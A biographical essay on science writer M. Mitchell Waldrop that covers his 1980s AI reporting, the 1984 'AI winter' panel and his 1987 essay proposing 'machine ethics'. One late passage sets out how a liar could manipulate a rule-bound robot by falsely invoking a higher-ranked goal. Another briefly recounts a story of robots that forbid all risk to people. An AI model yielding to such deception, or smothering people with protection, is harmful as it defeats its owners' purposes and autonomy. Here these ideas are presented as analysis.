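# M. Mitchell Waldrop: from particle physics to science writing and artificial intelligence

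## Physics, journalism school and Chemical & Engineering News, to 1980

M. Mitchell Waldrop (born 1947) is an American science writer who trained as a particle physicist. For most of the 1980s he covered artificial intelligence, among other subjects, for the journal *Science*. Companies were then starting to sell expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. He also wrote a book on AI for general readers, and later writers credit a 1987 essay of his with the first use of the term "machine ethics", meaning the study of how to give machines values or moral rules that govern their own behaviour.

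| Years | Degree, post or book |
|---|---|
| 1969 | Bachelor's degree, University of North Carolina (probable) |
| 1975 | PhD in elementary particle physics, University of Wisconsin |
| 1977 | Master's degree in journalism, University of Wisconsin |
| 1977–1978 | Writer, *Chemical & Engineering News*, Washington |
| 1978–1980 | West Coast bureau head, *Chemical & Engineering News*, Palo Alto |
| 1980–1991 | Senior writer, *Science* |
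| 1984–1991 | Isaac Asimov seminars (role unclear) |
| 1986–1990 | Contributor, Time-Life Books |
| 1987 | *Man-Made Minds*, on artificial intelligence |
| 1991–2003 | Freelance writer; contributing correspondent for *Science* until 1994 |
| 1992 | *Complexity*, on the Santa Fe Institute and the sciences of complexity |
| 2001 | *The Dream Machine*, on the history of computing |
| 2003–2006 | Media affairs, National Science Foundation |
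| 2007–2008 | Freelance writer |
| 2008–2010 | Editorial page editor, *Nature* |
| Until 2016 | Features editor, *Nature* |
| After 2016 | Freelance writer and editor |

Most of these dates appear in Open Road Media's *M. Mitchell Waldrop*, a publisher's author page. Computer History Museum's *M. Mitchell Waldrop*, ScienceWriters Meeting's *Mitch Waldrop* and Pulitzer Center's *M. Mitchell Waldrop* give them in nearly the same sentences. All four pages also list his subjects at *Science* in the same order, starting with physics and space and ending with psychology and neuroscience. The Computer History Museum page must predate August 2001, since it lists *The Dream Machine* as forthcoming. Waldrop probably supplied the text himself, as speakers and authors usually do, so the four pages amount to one source. That is no reason to doubt the dates, since people generally know when they changed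 jobs.

Several science-writing awards are listed beside Waldrop's name, one of them with the dates 1989 to 1993. Hardly anyone wins the same prize five years in a row, but people do serve on prize juries for that long. At least some of these entries may therefore record his work as a judge, so they are poor evidence that he won anything.

### A theorist at Wisconsin

One record of his time as a physicist is independent of the biographies that repeat one another. In 1975 the Energy Research & Development Administration, the US government agency that paid for much of the country's particle physics, asked research groups and laboratories to list their people. The resulting directory, *High Energy Physicists & Graduate Students* (1975), lists a graduate student at Wisconsin named "Waldrop, M", who took a bachelor's degree at the University of North Carolina in 1969 and came to Wisconsin the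 same year. This is very likely him, since the surname, initial, university and dates all fit, but the entry has no full first name to confirm it.

The entry lists his specialties as electrodynamics, field theory and particle theory. Particle physics is the study of the smallest constituents of matter and the forces between them. Electrodynamics covers the force between electric charges. In its quantum version, two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, the particles of light. Field theory is the mathematical language for describing such interactions. It treats every kind of particle as a disturbance in a field that fills all of space, much as a wave is a disturbance in water, and it gives rules for calculating the probability of each outcome of a collision. Particle theory is the broader effort to work out which particles should exist and how they should behave.

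So Waldrop was a theorist, working with equations rather than detectors. The Energy Research & Development Administration's census used separate labels for experimenters, such as "bubble chamber experiments", and about half of the 27 graduate students listed at Wisconsin had one. Waldrop was the only student to list electrodynamics among his specialties, and Bernice Durand, a staff physicist, was the only senior physicist there who did. This is not enough to show that she supervised him, because the census does not pair students with supervisors, and the biographies give neither a supervisor nor a thesis title. The exact problem he worked on for his doctorate remains unknown.

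### From physics to news writing

Waldrop finished his doctorate in 1975 and stayed at the same university for a master's degree in journalism, which he completed in 1977. He supported himself by working as a teaching assistant for seven semesters, in courses that included introductory physics, remedial algebra and introductory news writing.

He also worked as a research assistant for the university's University-Industry Research program, writing news releases and newsletter articles. The writer of a news release has to understand the research well enough to describe it to outsiders, but works for the institution that did it. A reporter is independent of that institution and can ask a rival laboratory whether the result is any good. Waldrop later did both kinds of work again, spending most of his career as a reporter or editor and three years in media affairs at the National Science Foundation,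 the federal agency that funds basic research.

Waldrop's published biographies list his degrees and jobs but don't say why he left physics. Jobs for new physics PhDs in the United States were scarce in the early 1970s, and many young theorists had to find other work, but nothing in the biographies connects his move to that shortage. He may simply have wanted to be a journalist, since he went on to take a degree in journalism.

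Waldrop describes the aim of his work on his personal website, *M. Mitchell Waldrop*. He compares it to a very long exposure by the Hubble Space Telescope that reveals newborn galaxies in an apparently empty patch of sky. He writes that he has tried "as a scientist and journalist" to find large patterns beneath the surface of things, which suggests that he sees the two occupations as continuous. His list of favourite questions also suggests this, because a physicist could have drawn up most of it. It includes what space and time are, how complexity arose in the universe and how life began.

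But Waldrop made this statement as an established writer looking back over some four decades. It is decent evidence of how he understands his career now, but only weakly indicates what he was thinking as a new PhD in 1975.

### Chemical & Engineering News

Waldrop's first reporting job, in 1977, was at *Chemical & Engineering News*, where he covered chemistry, a science he had not trained in. The magazine is the American Chemical Society's news publication; the society publishes research papers in separate journals. Its readers work in universities, government and the chemical industry, and it covers research along with the business and politics that affect them.

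The directory entry *Waldrop, M(orris) Mitchell* lists two postings during his three years at *Chemical & Engineering News*. He was a writer in Washington in 1977 and 1978, then head of the West Coast bureau in Palo Alto, California, until 1980. The shorter biographies combine the two as "writer and West Coast bureau chief", which omits his move across the country to run a bureau within about a year of starting.

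He planned, researched and wrote articles on the chemical sciences, including the part chemistry plays in the study of the Earth and other planets. Much of planetary science is chemistry. To work out how a planet formed, or why its surface is hot or cold, researchers need to know which gases its atmosphere contains and how they react with one another and with the rocks below. In December 1978, for example, NASA's Pioneer Venus mission dropped probes into the atmosphere of Venus to measure its composition directly.

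This was a considerable change of scale for a former particle theorist. Little of his specialised graduate work would have helped with a story about reactions in an atmosphere, but he could still use the more general skills of reading a technical paper, following a quantitative argument and asking a researcher sensible questions about it. He would need the same skills for the many fields he covered at his next employer.

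### What a journal's news section is

In 1980 Waldrop moved to *Science*, and much later he worked at *Nature*. Both journals are best known for publishing new research, but each issue also has a large section of journalism. He spent most of his career in these sections, and readers can easily misread his articles if they don't know how they differ from the research papers in the same issue.

Scientists write research papers about their own work. In peer review, a journal's editors send a submitted paper to other specialists, who look for errors and can recommend changes or rejection. A paper that passes is supposed to contain enough detail about methods and data for other researchers to judge the result and, ideally, repeat it.

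A science journalist writes news, usually about other people's work. The reporter reads the papers, interviews the researchers and tries to find someone who disagrees with them. An editor checks the article for accuracy and clarity, but referees do not review it, and it adds no new experimental results. The longest articles are news features, which may cover a whole field, including its disputes and funding problems, while a research paper normally sticks to one result.

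A reference to a news article in *Science* lists the author, title, journal, volume and page, just as a reference to a research paper does, so someone who sees "Waldrop" and "*Science*" in a list of references could easily mistake the article for AI research. When one of his articles from the 1980s describes what a program could do, the description may well be right, but it was not refereed and relies on what the researchers told him or had published, and on his own judgement of that material.

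News articles have an advantage because researchers will sometimes tell a reporter things they rarely put in a paper, especially if the reporter can follow the technical details. They might discuss how badly a rival's project is going, or whether their own field has promised its funders too much.

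## Reporting on artificial intelligence at Science, 1980 to 1991

Waldrop was a senior writer at *Science* for eleven years. The Computer History Museum's biography lists his subjects as physics, space, astronomy, computer science, artificial intelligence, molecular biology, psychology and neuroscience. He also covered global change, science policy and complexity theory, on which he later wrote a book. Several of these subjects overlapped with AI, because researchers built AI programs both to do useful work and to test ideas about how people think.

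By 1984 he was writing about AI at length. His news features in *Science* that year included "The Necessity of Knowledge", "Natural Language Understanding", "Computer Vision" and "Artificial Intelligence in Parallel". Neither his published biographies nor his remarks to AI researchers that summer explain why he took up the subject.

### What AI programs could do in 1984

Early AI researchers had hoped that a few general methods of reasoning would work on almost any problem. By the 1980s many of them believed that a program also needed a large store of facts and rules about its subject. At a panel discussion in Austin, Texas, in August 1984, B. Chandrasekaran, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, described this shift as the field's break with its past. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues published the discussion as *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985).

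Expert systems were the commercial result of this idea. Programmers wrote down a specialist's reasoning as rules of the form "if this, then that". In a program that recommends wine, one rule might be that fish calls for a white wine, and another that a white wine served with a rich sauce should be a Chardonnay. The program asks the user about the meal, applies the first rule, and uses its conclusion as an input to the second. A real system had hundreds or thousands of such rules, according to the wall text of the Computer History Museum exhibition *Expert Systems* (1985).

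The same text puts the number of expert systems in industrial use at several hundred. Yet a member of the audience in Austin could think of only one clear recent success, R1, a program at Digital Equipment Corporation that worked out how to assemble the parts of a customer's computer order. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had developed R1, named several others but admitted that he didn't know how much most of them were saving their owners. Both counts could be right, since a company can install a program and get little out of it.

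Language was harder. In the sentence "The dog chased the cat up the tree and waited under it," grammar alone allows "it" to mean the cat, but readers pick the tree because of what they know about dogs, cats and trees. Roger Schank's group at Yale tried to supply such knowledge through scripts, which are outlines of familiar events. If a story mentions only that a man ordered soup and left a tip, a program with a restaurant script can infer that he probably ate the soup. But somebody has to write a script for each situation, and ordinary life contains an enormous number of them.

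A computer vision program starts with a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each point in an image. A dark patch could be a black object in sunlight or a white one in shadow, and a flat image doesn't directly show how far away anything is. The program therefore has to combine the numbers with assumptions about how surfaces and light behave.

Parallel computing uses many processors at once, while an ordinary computer of the time carried out one instruction after another. It appealed to AI researchers partly because the brain's nerve cells also work simultaneously. Chandrasekaran warned the Austin audience against expecting too much from speed. He thought people were assuming that existing programs needed only more rules and faster machines, when researchers still had only weak theories of what knowledge is and how to use it.

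### Japan, the Pentagon and the salesmen

Governments were by then spending heavily on the field. Japan had started its Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year effort to build parallel computers for logical reasoning. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck presented it to Americans as a challenge in their book *The Fifth Generation*. They wrote that machines were beginning to produce knowledge, often faster and better than the people who had taught them. An article from the Alicia Patterson Foundation quotes this passage and mentions the fear that Japan would soon corner the market.

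A critical reviewer of a book by the pair, writing in The New York Review of Books, pointed out that Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies that sold AI software. The reviewer also summarised one of their great discoveries as the finding that a computer meant to act in the real world needs to know something about it. That summary is a bit unfair, because researchers had spent years learning how much knowledge a program needs and how hard it is to write down. Feigenbaum's commercial interest was still a good reason to treat the forecasts with care.

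The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing programme in 1983. Its goals included a self-driving vehicle, which required computer vision, and an assistant for fighter pilots. Historians know an unusual amount about the programme's inner workings because Alex Roland and Philip Shiman had access to DARPA's archives for their book on it, which the essayist Gwern discusses.

Companies were also promoting AI hard. In *Machinery of the Mind*, the journalist George Johnson describes the 1984 convention of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), where the Austin panel took place. In a brochure for ART, a package that handled some of the messier details of building an expert system, the vendor Inference Corporation declared that AI had "finally come of age". Johnson heard much the same from others there. A list of talks in Computers and People (1985) shows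 some of the uses that engineers had in mind, including the cabling of the Space Shuttle, metal manufacturing and various jobs at Boeing.

### The panel on the "dark ages"

The excitement worried older AI researchers. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, organized the Austin panel to ask whether business and the military expected too much and, if so, who was to blame. He began with a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing's vehicles would fail to drive, the Fifth Generation would make no progress, every start-up would collapse and the big companies would lose interest. Nobody could get money for AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects.

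Some people were already calling this scenario an "AI winter". McDermott considered even a mild one unlikely, but he wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

Waldrop spoke first, representing the press, and began by discussing the public. Earlier that week he had been in New York state at a seminar that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov ran every year. The topic for 1984 was AI, and people from many backgrounds spent several days drafting a "human impact statement" for it. Waldrop and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, were among the experts there to answer questions. Waldrop remained connected with the seminars until 1991, according to *Waldrop, M(orris) Mitchell*, though perhaps in a different role.

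He found the result a mixture of silliness and seriousness, with little real insight into AI, but he learned a good deal from the questions. Hardly anyone distinguished AI from computers in general. Education excited people most, especially the idea of computers teaching their children. Their next interests, in order, were what AI might reveal about human thought, medicine, for which their hopes were rather vague, and searching large databases. Waldrop noticed that AI researchers ranked the same subjects in roughly the reverse order.

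The participants also had strong fears, which Waldrop sorted into three anxieties:

- **Big Brother**, after George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*: computers would erode privacy and freedom. Parents asked who would write the teaching programs, since those people would influence what children learned and how they thought.
- **Frankenstein**: machines would replace people and put them out of work.
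- **Modern Times**, after Charlie Chaplin's film about a factory worker: people would become cogs in a vast system, and rigid machines would force everyone to conform.

The second name is a little misleading, because Frankenstein's creature turns on its maker, while Waldrop was talking about unemployment. People feared what governments and employers would do with computers, and what life among inflexible machines would be like. None of the three fears involved a machine acting on its own purposes.

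Waldrop called the group a very good cross-section of the public, but its members were probably more interested in computers than most people, since they had given up several days to discuss AI with Isaac Asimov. His report is therefore better evidence of which worries existed than of how common they were.

### Why the coverage was bad

Nobody in Austin seemed to think that the press covered AI well, and Waldrop said his colleagues had often heard him rant about imbecile reporters and shallow television. He thought the main trouble was that reporters and AI researchers disagreed about which issues mattered. Reporters share the interests of their society, so they wanted to know about jobs, schools and privacy, while the researchers wanted to talk about their programs. He rejected the usual explanations, such as short deadlines, lack of space and the hunt for exciting headlines.

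He therefore asked the researchers to decide what a good story about AI would contain, and to work out what they wanted to say before a reporter arrived. He said that few reporters would be excited by the latest technique for "backward chaining", where a program starts from a possible conclusion and looks for facts to support it, and that they would be suspicious of an expert system the researcher hoped to sell the following month. He also said that contempt for journalists would not help, and reminded the audience that some had studied predicate calculus, a branch of formal logic, and understood it perfectly well.

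This account is plausible, though Waldrop probably dismissed deadlines too quickly. A few sentences later he asked researchers to help conscientious reporters who were trying to learn as much as they could in limited time. Deadlines are part of the problem if such reporters get things wrong for lack of time.

Waldrop mainly wanted AI researchers, as a community, to think about the public's fears and take some kind of position on them. He answered the excuses he expected to hear. To researchers who might say that robots were displacing factory workers and AI had nothing to do with it, Waldrop replied that they were designing the robots' vision systems. Others might say that a tyrant doesn't need computers. He agreed that Hitler had managed without them, but he thought computers could make tyrannical tendencies worse, and he imagined a language program that monitored telephone calls. He added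 that some people would lose their careers to expert systems, at least for a time.

Waldrop argued that society expected physicists to care about arms control and chemists to care about toxic waste, so it could reasonably expect AI researchers to care about the human effects of their work. He wasn't asking for left-wing speeches or predictions of doom, and he thought AI could also make computers flexible and personal and create a lot of wealth. He added that if researchers had something substantial to say on these questions, reporters would have less need to strain for dramatic headlines.

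### Schank's reply

Roger Schank told the audience that the press was completely irrelevant. When he entered the field twenty years earlier, people who heard about his work were surprised that computers couldn't already do it. He expected people always to react that way, whatever they read in *Time* or *Newsweek*. He said that *Science* had responsible reporters, but that few members of the public read it.

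Schank's concern was the opinion of big business. Companies such as Xerox, Exxon and Hewlett-Packard were setting up AI groups, but there weren't enough trained people, so they staffed the groups with employees who had read a book or two. He expected these groups to produce less than their managers hoped. The companies' presidents would then complain to senior Defense Department officials, bypassing the DARPA staff who understood the research, and the government would lose interest.

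He was even more worried about the science. Young researchers were joining companies to build products while the basic problems were still far from solved. Schank, who had a start-up of his own, recalled telling a colleague that its educational software drew on ideas from AI but contained no AI. The colleague replied that it sounded like expert systems.

Schank answered Drew McDermott's question about funding fairly well, but he didn't address Waldrop's request. Even if newspapers had no influence on research budgets, people could still lose their jobs to expert systems, and the designers of those systems could be partly responsible. Schank didn't discuss these fears, and none of the later speakers took up Waldrop's proposal for a common position.

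The others mostly argued about whether a winter would come. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures but enough important successes to keep government money flowing. John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would walk away, because he thought most would become better informed. Chandrasekaran predicted an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink without bursting. Drew McDermott had listed the renaming of projects as a symptom of a winter, and a man from a large company then said that his four-person AI group was already trying to drop the term "AI" to keep expectations down.

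### Steam engines and three-day wonders

Waldrop spoke twice more. The first time, he took up Chandrasekaran's point that researchers can build useful things and do science at the same time. He said the engineers who developed the steam engine were trying to solve immediate practical problems, but they had to understand heat and work to do so. Sadi Carnot, a French engineer who studied the efficiency of these engines, helped found thermodynamics, the general theory of heat and energy.

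Practical work on expert systems might eventually teach researchers something fundamental about intelligence, as steam engines led to Carnot's theory of heat engines. But Carnot published in 1824, more than a century after the first commercial steam engines, and his theory depended on his willingness to ask a general question about all heat engines. Schank was afraid that AI was losing people who would ask such questions.

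Later someone asked how to stop sensational journalism from feeding a cycle of boom and bust. Waldrop said he couldn't make the *National Enquirer* go away. He called the excitement a longer version of a three-day wonder and said it would blow over when the press found something else. He was surprised that Michael Jackson hadn't ended it already. He also doubted that it had much effect on serious decision-makers, a view fairly close to Schank's.

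Waldrop had said earlier that exaggerated expectations were common at Asimov's seminar, but now he said that he'd had to keep raising people's ideas of what, for instance, a teaching machine might do. The two statements are consistent if people vaguely believed that computers could do anything but had modest expectations of any particular program. John McDermott had noticed the same pattern among potential customers. Waldrop finished by teasing the researchers, who he thought seemed to assume that everyone else was inflexible and incapable of learning, like a computer.

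### After the boom

The expert-systems boom ended in disappointment. As neural networks were becoming the next fashion, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that expert systems had been mildly successful in industry but had not met expectations. He blamed their narrow rules. A program could do well on the cases its developers had foreseen but fail badly on one just outside them, and broadening the rules had proved very difficult.

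On this account, the technology itself disappointed its users, which supports Schank's view that business experience mattered more than newspaper articles but doesn't confirm his prediction that company presidents would complain to the Pentagon. Some of the technology survived under other names. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) covers the successes and failures of 1980s AI start-ups, and its title resembles Schank's remark that his own products looked less like AI as they improved.

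In 1988 Waldrop wrote in *Science* about Soar, an example of the basic research Schank wanted more of. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon, another founder of AI, developed Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Like an expert system, it used if-then rules, but it could also add to them. It treated every task as a search, choosing one step after another to get from the present situation to a goal. When its rules didn't settle which step to take, it made that choice into a smaller problem and solved it first. It then stored the answer as a new rule so it wouldn't get stuck in the same place again.

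Newell thought psychology had too many small theories, each covering a few experiments. He offered Soar as a candidate for a single theory of memory, learning and problem-solving. Some psychologists later objected that a modeller could adjust such a flexible program to match almost any result.

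## Man-Made Minds and the 1987 essay on machine values

Waldrop's first book, *Man-Made Minds: The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, came out in 1987 from Walker and Company in New York. It has 280 pages, according to the library record *Man-made minds* (1987), including an 18-page bibliography. That is long for a popular book, and it helped readers find the research papers behind the journalism.

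The library subject headings for Waldrop's *Man-Made Minds* include logic, semantics, computer languages, problem solving, industrial robots and military strategy, so the book seems to cover both the science and what companies and the Pentagon wanted from it. Much of this overlaps with his 1984 news features in *Science*, and the book probably grew out of them, though subject headings are only a rough guide to a book's contents.

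The book's subtitle is hopeful, but the part Waldrop published separately, as the essay "A Question of Responsibility", is more wary. In it he assumes that computers and robots will become more and more intelligent, and worries about what people will ask them to do. He had taken much the same attitude on the Austin panel in 1984.

David King's *Artificial Intelligence*, written for The Scientist, reviewed *Man-Made Minds* together with Stuart Goldkind's *Machines and Intelligence*, a critique of arguments that AI is impossible. King began by noting that after thirty years people still disagreed about whether AI could be done at all. He wondered whether software sold as AI should carry a warning that the science behind it might not be possible. He introduced the two books as contemporary summaries of this debate.

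The description fits Goldkind better than Waldrop. At least in "A Question of Responsibility", Waldrop is much more interested in how intelligent machines ought to behave than in whether they are possible.

### The essay and the Three Laws

The AAAI's *AI Magazine* published the essay in spring 1987. The magazine had also printed the panel discussion by McDermott and colleagues, so Waldrop was now offering his own position to much the same audience. His essay is the first article in AI Magazine's *Vol. 8 No. 1* (1987). It is twelve pages long, according to *AI Magazine, Volume 8* in the computer science index dblp.

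Waldrop opens with Asimov, who introduced his Three Laws of Robotics in the story "Runaround" in 1942, as the American Museum of Natural History's *Revisiting Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* recounts. In outline, the laws are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

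Asimov was tired of stories in which a robot turns on its maker. He imagined robots as engineered products, and the laws as safety features, like the guard on a saw. The laws are ranked, and each gives way to those above it.

But the ranking doesn't work smoothly even in Asimov's own fiction. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. They give the order casually, and the manufacturer has strengthened this expensive robot's drive to protect itself. At a certain distance from the pool, the order and the drive balance, and the robot runs in circles. An article in Scientific American describes a worse case from "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), where human bullies order a robot to take himself apart. The Second Law requires him to obey, and he can't fight back because he might hurt them.

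### Values that nobody meant to build in

Waldrop next asks how much responsibility people should hand over to machines. The question hardly matters for a program that recommends wine, since the diner can ignore the advice. It matters more when a program acts before anyone checks its decision, or when people have stopped checking because it is usually right.

Obedient, well-meaning robots could still be a problem. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots are built to serve people and guard them from harm. They do this so thoroughly that they forbid anything risky, and people are left with nothing to do. The robots are following the purpose their makers gave them, which sounded fine but left out everything else that people care about.

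Waldrop's central claim is that intelligent machines will "embody values, assumptions, and purposes" whether or not their programmers intend it. He concludes that people should think explicitly about what those values are, and that perhaps they need "a theory and practice of machine ethics" in the spirit of Asimov's laws.

A programmer who tells a hospital's scheduling program to minimise the average wait for an operation may regard this as a purely technical choice. The program will tend to put short operations first, because finishing several quickly lowers the average, and a patient who needs a long one will wait longer. Someone has decided that this patient matters less, even if nobody in the hospital has ever said so.

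In this sense Waldrop's claim is almost certainly right. Any program that chooses among outcomes has to favour some over others, and leaving a consideration out gives it a weight of zero. It doesn't follow that the program holds values as a person does, or understands what a patient is, but his argument doesn't depend on either.

If programmers build in values without noticing, perhaps the programmers, rather than the machines, need training in ethics. That would probably be enough for the hospital scheduler, where somebody should notice the long-operation patients and change the formula. It works less well for a program that meets situations its programmers never considered, because they can't decide each case in advance. They have to give the program something general from which it can work out what to do. Waldrop thought he had seen an early example of this.

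### Carbonell's program and the Panama Canal

The example came from Jaime Carbonell, who had written his doctoral thesis at Yale under Roger Schank. Carbonell was interested in subjective understanding, the way people with different aims interpret the same event differently. His program, POLITICS, read a sentence of political news and answered questions as an American conservative or liberal might.

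*The Counterplanning Process* (Carbonell, 1979) gave a sample run in which the conservative version of the program was given a report that Congress was expected to approve the Panama Canal treaty. Using a script for how a legislature works, of the kind Schank's group used, the program inferred that Congress would vote in favour and that the treaty would take effect. It then looked up the treaty's main provisions in its memory and found that control of the Canal Zone would pass from the United States to Panama.

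The program then compared this result with a ranked set of goals, called a goal hierarchy. In the conservative version, the main American goals were to contain communism and, as a means to this, to keep a strong defence. The main Soviet goal was world domination. The program concluded that the treaty would reduce American military strength and make it harder to deter the Soviet Union, and that the Soviet Union would now want the canal.

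When asked what the United States should do, POLITICS answered that Congress should vote against the treaty. It reached this answer using rules for what Carbonell called counterplanning, which means planning against an opponent who is trying to interfere. When asked how a Soviet takeover might happen, it answered that Torrijos, Panama's leader, was a communist and would let the Soviet Union control the country.

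Carbonell kept the reasoning process for the liberal version but replaced the goals. In this version, world peace was the main aim of both the United States and the Soviet Union, and humanitarian goals ranked above a strong defence.

A simplified case shows how the ranking of goals alone can change the answer. Suppose two programs have the same information: the treaty gives Panama the canal, this slightly reduces the military strength of the United States, and rejecting the treaty makes fighting in Panama more likely. Carbonell's sample run doesn't include the last item, but it is a fair assumption, since riots over the Canal Zone had killed more than twenty people in 1964. Each program chooses by its highest-ranked goal and uses the next one only to break a tie.

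| | Defence-first program | Peace-first program |
|---|---|---|
| Highest goal | Strong defence | Peace |
| Second goal | Peace | Strong defence |
| Approving the treaty | Damages the highest goal | Serves the highest goal |
| Rejecting the treaty | Serves the highest goal | Damages the highest goal |
| Conclusion | Reject | Approve |

Neither program has made a mistake in reasoning, and more information about the canal wouldn't necessarily bring them together.

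In Carbonell's actual program, the two versions don't quite share their facts. The conservative version assumes that the Soviet Union wants to dominate the world, while the other assumes that it wants peace. These are beliefs about another country's aims, which could be true or false, but Carbonell stored them with the goals as part of each ideology. Much of the conservative version's case against the treaty depends on its belief about the Soviet Union. If the Soviet Union didn't want to take the canal, the only remaining objection would be the loss of military strength.

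The distinction also matters for ethics, because people who disagree about a treaty may want the same things but expect different consequences. A programmer who treats the whole disagreement as one of values could encode a mistaken belief as a moral principle.

### From goal hierarchies to ethical machines

Waldrop saw in Carbonell's work "a glimmer" of how computers might make ethical choices. He argued that if a hierarchy of goals can steer a program's reasoning, someone might well be able to write one that embodies ethical concepts. The hard part, he added, would as always be stating precisely what those concepts should be.

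The first half of this is sound. POLITICS did reason differently when Carbonell changed its goals, and a list of humanitarian goals is a legitimate input. But the same method would work equally well with a torturer's goals. Carbonell showed that values can direct a program, but making those values good is a separate task.

A program also has to recognise when an event affects a goal. POLITICS could infer that giving up the canal would weaken American defence because its memory contained the treaty's provisions and the canal's military value. A goal such as "do not harm people" would require similar knowledge about medicine, traffic, money, insults and nearly everything else people do. AI researchers had already faced this problem with scripts and expert systems.

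Strict rankings also cause problems. The peace-first program in the table would give up any amount of defence for the smallest improvement in the chance of peace. Most liberals, and even most pacifists, would not go that far. Carbonell's rules were more flexible, because a planner could give up a goal that became too burdensome. In his example, a prison guard who would have to keep a gun on a prisoner for the whole sentence may decide that letting him escape is less of a burden. But POLITICS could determine only whether a plan would make an outcome more or less likely, not how likely the outcome was. Many moral decisions depend on how likely the outcomes are, such as when a surgeon weighs a small risk of death against a good chance of relief from pain.

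Carbonell's work also contains a warning directly relevant to Asimov's laws. One of his counterplanning strategies is to threaten a goal that the opponent ranks higher than the present one. In the strategy's "trick option", the planner only makes the opponent believe that the higher goal is in danger. For example, a prisoner might persuade the guard that he is about to blow up the prison, so that the guard runs to save his own life and the prisoner escapes.

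If the guard were a robot that obeyed the Three Laws, it would always put preventing harm to humans first. A thief who knew this could get it to leave a warehouse unguarded by telling it that someone was drowning outside. A fixed and public ranking makes the robot predictable, which is good for safety, but it also makes the robot easier for a liar to manipulate.

Waldrop concedes part of this in the same passage as his proposal, to his credit, but he describes the difficulty mainly as one of precision. Carbonell's example suggests that precision isn't enough. Carbonell stated both a conservative and a liberal ideology precisely enough for a computer to run them, but that didn't settle which one a computer *should* run. Some moral concepts may be impossible for anyone to define exactly, while others have several exact definitions, offered by different groups, that conflict.

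### LaChat and the robots in Pakistan

*AI Magazine* had published an article on these problems less than a year earlier, Michael LaChat's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (1986), which went through Asimov's laws clause by clause. LaChat taught at a Methodist theological school in Ohio and had helped teach a course on minds, machines and morals with a mathematician. He complained that philosophers and theologians had mostly ignored AI and left its moral questions to people with little training in ethics.

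LaChat pointed out that the First Law combines a duty not to harm people with a duty to help them. The two can conflict, as when a robot can save one person only by injuring another. The duty to help also has no obvious limit. LaChat asked whether every robot should go to Pakistan or somewhere else to do the most good, and how long a robot should spend calculating before it acts.

He objected to the word "must" in the Third Law as well. People praise a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, but they don't blame one who fails to. Asimov's laws make every such sacrifice obligatory for a robot.

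As an alternative, LaChat discussed the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, telling the truth and showing gratitude. Ross put not harming people above helping them, but he mostly left the duties unranked and thought a person has to judge which matters most in each case. LaChat suspected that no hierarchy of principles could do justice to moral choice, and that a sophisticated AI might pick its own rules by trial and error. This is a more serious objection to Waldrop's proposal than the lack of precise definitions, because if Ross was right, a programmer could define every duty perfectly and still have no complete ranking to give the machine.

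LaChat didn't think the task was hopeless, though. He mentioned a project in which a programmer worked with an outstanding medical diagnostician. The doctor experienced his diagnoses as intuition, but with a lot of prodding he broke them down into logical steps. Moral judgment might turn out to be similar, although it usually can't be checked against later events the way a diagnosis can.

The two writers differ most in whose interests they put first. LaChat spends much of his article on the interests of the machine, while Waldrop is concerned with the people who will have to live with the machines' decisions. LaChat asks whether it would be wrong to create an artificial person at all, and compares the attempt to a medical experiment on a subject who can't consent and may not benefit. He concludes that it would be wrong on the face of it, unless the makers could guarantee the conditions for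 a decent existence.

Waldrop's closing argument is again close to LaChat's. He argues that trying to build ethical machines would be valuable for its own sake, because it would force people to re-examine their ideas of right and wrong. He admits that religion and philosophy have done this for millennia, but says people would now have to explain themselves to something that knows nothing about them. He compares the computer to a Martian and to a mirror. LaChat had already written that imagining an artificial person gives people some distance on themselves, and that asking how to wire morality into a robot is much like asking how to raise children. LaChat thought little of the effort would be wasted even if nobody ever built such a machine.

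The argument is attractive and at least partly true. The problem with the First Law is easy to miss until someone imagines a robot following it literally. But comparing the computer to a mirror gives it a bit too much credit. A programmer who needs a working program will be tempted to keep the parts of morality that fit into rules and drop the rest, and could then mistake the result for an accurate description of human ethics.

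### Who coined "machine ethics"?

An older version of Wikipedia's article *Machine ethics* said the first use of the term "seems to be" Waldrop's, in this essay. Editors later removed the qualification, and the article now states that he coined it.

The older wording was better, because searching can't fully prove a claim of first use and a single earlier example would disprove it. "Machine ethics" also combines two ordinary words in an obvious way, so somebody may well have written it in passing before 1987.

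The subject was older than the essay. *Responsible Computers?* (Wilks, 1985), a position paper for a leading AI conference, discussed how people might apply blame and punishment to computers, and how computers might take on social obligations. In 1986, LaChat covered much of the same ground as Waldrop without using Waldrop's name for it, and cited the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who had argued in 1976 that people should not let an intelligent machine do some things. Waldrop added the name and the suggestion that the subject needed both a theory and a practice.

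The name "machine ethics" didn't catch on at once. The philosopher Peter Danielson called his 1992 book on using computers to model moral reasoning *Artificial Morality*. Researchers began to meet regularly to discuss such questions only in the 2000s. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen presented a paper called "Towards Machine Ethics" at an AAAI workshop in 2004, and the AAAI held a symposium on machine ethics the following year.

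Anderson and Anderson's *Machine Ethics* (2007) made the case for the field in *AI Magazine*, twenty years after Waldrop's essay appeared there. Their first reason was that machines' present and future actions have ethical consequences that researchers shouldn't neglect. They also asked AI researchers to respect the expertise of ethicists.

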